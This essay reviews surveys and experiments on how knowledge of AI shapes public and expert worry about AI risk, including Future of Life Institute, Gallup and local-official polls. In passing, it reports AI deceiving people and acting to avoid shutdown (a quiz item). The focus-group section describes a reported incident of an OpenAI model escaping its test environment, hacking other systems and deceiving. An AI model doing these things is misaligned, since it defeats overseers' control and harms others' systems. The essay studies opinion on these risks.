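The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. Its quiz listed 16 things and asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do them. About a quarter of the 2,000 respondents got at least 12 right, and 15 percent got seven or fewer. The survey then described superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and asked whether various risks and benefits were good reasons for or against building it. The table gives the percentage of each group that held each view.

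| View | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79 | 65 | 48 |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to build it | 77 | 66 | 52 |
| Solving major scientific challenges is a good reason to build it | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| Somebody will develop superhuman AI | 77 | 66 | 54 |

People who knew more about current AI were more likely to expect superhuman AI and to take its dangers seriously, as the hypothesis predicts.

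However, part of the pattern may come from the quiz. Two of its items were about whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. "Already can" was scored as the correct answer to both, and fewer than half of respondents chose it. Anyone who has followed the warnings about AI will have heard of such behaviour, so reading those warnings could both raise people's scores and make them more worried. A better test would leave out these two items and check whether people who know about other abilities, such as writing software, are still more worried than people who don't.

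The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Respondents had to say whether each risk was a good or bad reason *not* to develop the technology, and between 22 and 24 percent called each of the six risks a bad reason. Some of them must have thought the risk was far-fetched, but others may have meant only that extinction would be bad. People who misread questions or hurry through surveys would do poorly on the quiz and give muddled answers about extinction, which would link quiz scores to those answers even if beliefs about AI had no effect. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about most of the benefits, which fits this explanation. They were younger and much less likely to have been to college.

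The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. Respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits. This description may have raised everyone's concern, but since all the groups read it, it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

The hypothesis fits people who use AI a lot less well. If familiarity with capable systems caused alarm, daily users should have been among the most alarmed. Instead, 39 percent of them supported unrestricted development, the same share as among low scorers. So did 46 percent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 52 percent of those who worked in AI. High scorers claimed less knowledge, with 45 percent saying they had only a basic understanding. Some self-described experts were probably overconfident. But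 daily users may know well what AI can do and have a low h because they like it or earn their living from it.

Many of the people who objected to developing expert-level AI under current conditions had little knowledge or experience of AI. Fifty-eight percent said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding, and 30 percent had never used an AI tool. Any who remembered a disappointing chatbot were evidently not reassured by it.

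### Changing what people hear

Surveys like this can't show whether learning more about AI makes people worry. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment on a related question with 2,440 American adults. Three groups received forecasts that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about job losses than 2060 did. They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. Together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change views on policy.

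The lack of a difference is surprising, because a 50-year-old has far more to fear from job losses in 2026 than in 2060. Participants may have been thinking about society rather than themselves, or they may not have believed the early dates. The university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, suggests that they found claims of imminent disruption less credible. If so, the experiment did little to change what they believed, and it can't show what would happen if they came to believe that powerful AI was close. The release's title also overstates the result, because participants who worried equally about 2026 and 2060 may have been very worried about both.

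Showing people what AI can do might change their attitudes more than giving them a date. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of LLMs performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues instead tested general political statements on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A pessimistic statement about AI and automation raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. In a smaller follow-up about two months later, the researchers no longer found an effect.

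Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a similar contrast in focus groups. In July, the firm told participants that the heads of AI companies had themselves warned of catastrophe, which impressed liberals more than conservatives. In August, it replaced these warnings with newly public details of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and they stopped treating catastrophic risk as fearmongering. The firm was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, and it also changed other parts of the script, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But news of what a current model has done is the kind of evidence that should sway someone who thinks AI is nothing new.

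A talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 produced larger changes, in an audience that was already worried. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes presenting the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. They answered how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

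The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so a small shift in answers could move the median up a whole range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 did not change them.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Sensible people would respond this way if the talk was informative, since an argument should sway someone who has never heard it more than someone who has weighed it for years, but the same pattern would appear if newcomers were easy to persuade. Kestin and Soares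 asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so some people who had changed their minds may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

The study had no comparison group, and the man trying to persuade the audience was one of its two authors. Respondents may have felt some pressure to agree, although the poll was anonymous. They had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and their average before the talk was 50.5 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. Most importantly for the hypothesis, the survey didn't measure what people thought AI could do, so the talk could have raised their c, their h, or both.

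Members of the public changed their estimates much less in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal set of polls by AI Impacts. After reading one argument that AI might threaten humanity, people raised their estimates by about 1.3 points on average. Twenty percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them. People rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling. In a small early round that printed counterarguments underneath, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

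The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. The claim was that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, with 5 percent as an example. Respondents' initial estimates had a median of 11 percent and an average of 24, so a reader of the post suggested that people had moved down towards the number they were shown. This may have been anchoring or reasonable deference to experts. Either way, the warning may have reassured people who were already more worried than the experts.

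### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Both surveys asked the same questions. ChatGPT was released between them, in November 2022, and changed what millions of people knew about AI.

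In 2022, 37 percent thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive and 35 percent thought it would be negative. By 2023, 22 percent expected a positive effect and 55 percent a negative one. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

This fits the idea that people worry more once they see a capable system, but not perfectly. The negative camp grew by 20 points, and the positive camp shrank by 15. If officials had learned only that AI was more powerful than expected, both camps could have grown at the expense of the undecided, because some officials might have become more hopeful and others more fearful, depending on what they thought people would do with it. Officials seem to have changed their minds about whether AI would be good, and perhaps also about how powerful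 it was.

The second survey ran in May and June 2023. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so news coverage could have made even officials who had never used ChatGPT more worried. Hatz and colleagues also caution that they can't rule out other influences. More than half of the officials across the two surveys said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so many were probably taking cues from others.

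### Fear without admiration

Many of the harms that worry people don't require AI to be clever. In the surveys of local officials, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 64 percent expected it to make data less secure. An employer could flag every message containing the word "union" with a program no more sophisticated than ELIZA. A person can fear this without believing that a chatbot understands anything, and learning that it doesn't would do little to reassure them.

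Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that people still thought AI was worse than humans at every task covered by both the 2023 and 2026 surveys, including driving and giving medical advice. Seventy-nine percent nevertheless expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Only 27 percent had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

Gallup's figures over time fit a simple link even less well. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI drove worse than people fell by seven points, and the share who thought it gave worse medical advice fell by five. If respect for AI's abilities were driving concern, concern should have grown. But the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Something other than the perceived quality of AI must have caused the fall and the later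 rise.

Fear of losing one's own job does seem to rise with experience of the technology. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers who used generative AI at work saw, on average, a 25 percent chance of losing their job to it within two years, compared with 18 percent among those who didn't. Among users in the same broad occupation, those who used it ten more hours a week gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher on average. Those who used AI for programming or mathematics tended to be more afraid than those who used it for writing. The researchers think workers learn from watching AI do a central part of their job.

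That supports the hypothesis, though the causation may partly run the other way, because people who fear being replaced have a good reason to practise with AI. The fear also came before any clear effect on jobs, since Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fear of replacement is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's finding that daily users were relatively relaxed about AI development, because a programmer can fear for their salary and still want development to continue.

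In a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, more people expected danger from AI than expected it to match human ability. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) report in *When Will AI Transform Society?* that 28 percent believed AI would lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as humans. But 34 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 41 percent expected a major increase in unemployment. So at least some people expected uncontrollable superintelligence without expecting machines to match humans at every job. These beliefs may be consistent, because a machine could be intelligent enough to escape human control and still be worse than people at some manual jobs, such as hairdressing.

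The Swedish researchers also grouped people by how they answered. One group, 11 percent of the sample, expected little from AI. Only a third of them foresaw major medical breakthroughs, and about 8 percent foresaw mass unemployment. These are the people the hypothesis describes, and they rated their own knowledge of AI lower than the optimists did. It isn't clear from the survey whether old chatbots had shaped their views. A much larger group, 42 percent, expected medical breakthroughs and most of the dangers too.

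People who dislike AI can be more afraid of losing control of it than people who like it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimated that 64 percent of people who rejected the idea that AI makes life easier were highly concerned about it becoming uncontrollable, compared with 23 percent of those who strongly agreed. Disliking AI isn't the same as thinking it weak, since someone may reject its usefulness because they expect it to be powerful and hostile.

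Experts' disagreement about AI risk is partly about what kind of thing AI will be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, some of whom were less familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors). Of that group, 41 percent agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term. A researcher who sees AI as a tool may expect it to become extremely capable and still not fear it. This is a disagreement about h. Studying safety may have taught people something about h, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to study safety.

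People can worry about distant and present dangers at the same time. In a University of Zurich experiment reported by Neuroscience News, reading about existential threats made participants more afraid of them, but participants remained much more worried about current problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper attributes the weak response to existential risk to people's trouble with exponential growth, their reluctance to think about death, and the lack of any connection to their own lives. Of these explanations, only trouble with exponential growth would involve underrating AI.

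Support for AI rules may not depend on beliefs about capability or risk, since someone can want companies to report dangerous incidents without deciding how intelligent the systems are. In the first round of the Engagious focus groups, participants backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

### Rapid progress without an all-powerful AI

Some people rate AI's abilities very highly but doubt that superintelligence will sweep society's institutions aside. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects will arrive more slowly, because people and organisations have to change before they can use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published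 by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years, so a faster supply of promising molecules won't cure most diseases soon. They think the discussion should then turn to whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers, whereas people who treat existing institutions as fixed stop at the delay.

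Their doubts about capability concern current systems. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and a repeat could prove them wrong within months. A critic anchored to old chatbots would have little reason to do this.

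The argument from slow institutions is more convincing about benefits than about harms. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but someone can use a model to break into a hospital's computers without waiting for any institution to approve it. Slow organisations may make such attacks worse, because they take longer to repair their systems. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and want it to become central.

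Their remaining disagreement with people such as Soares is about whether a system far more capable than humans would still depend on human cooperation. If it would, the slowness of hospitals, courts and companies could limit the damage as well as the benefits, but if it could get around them, that slowness would offer little protection. Both sides could agree about everything current models can do and still give very different values for h.
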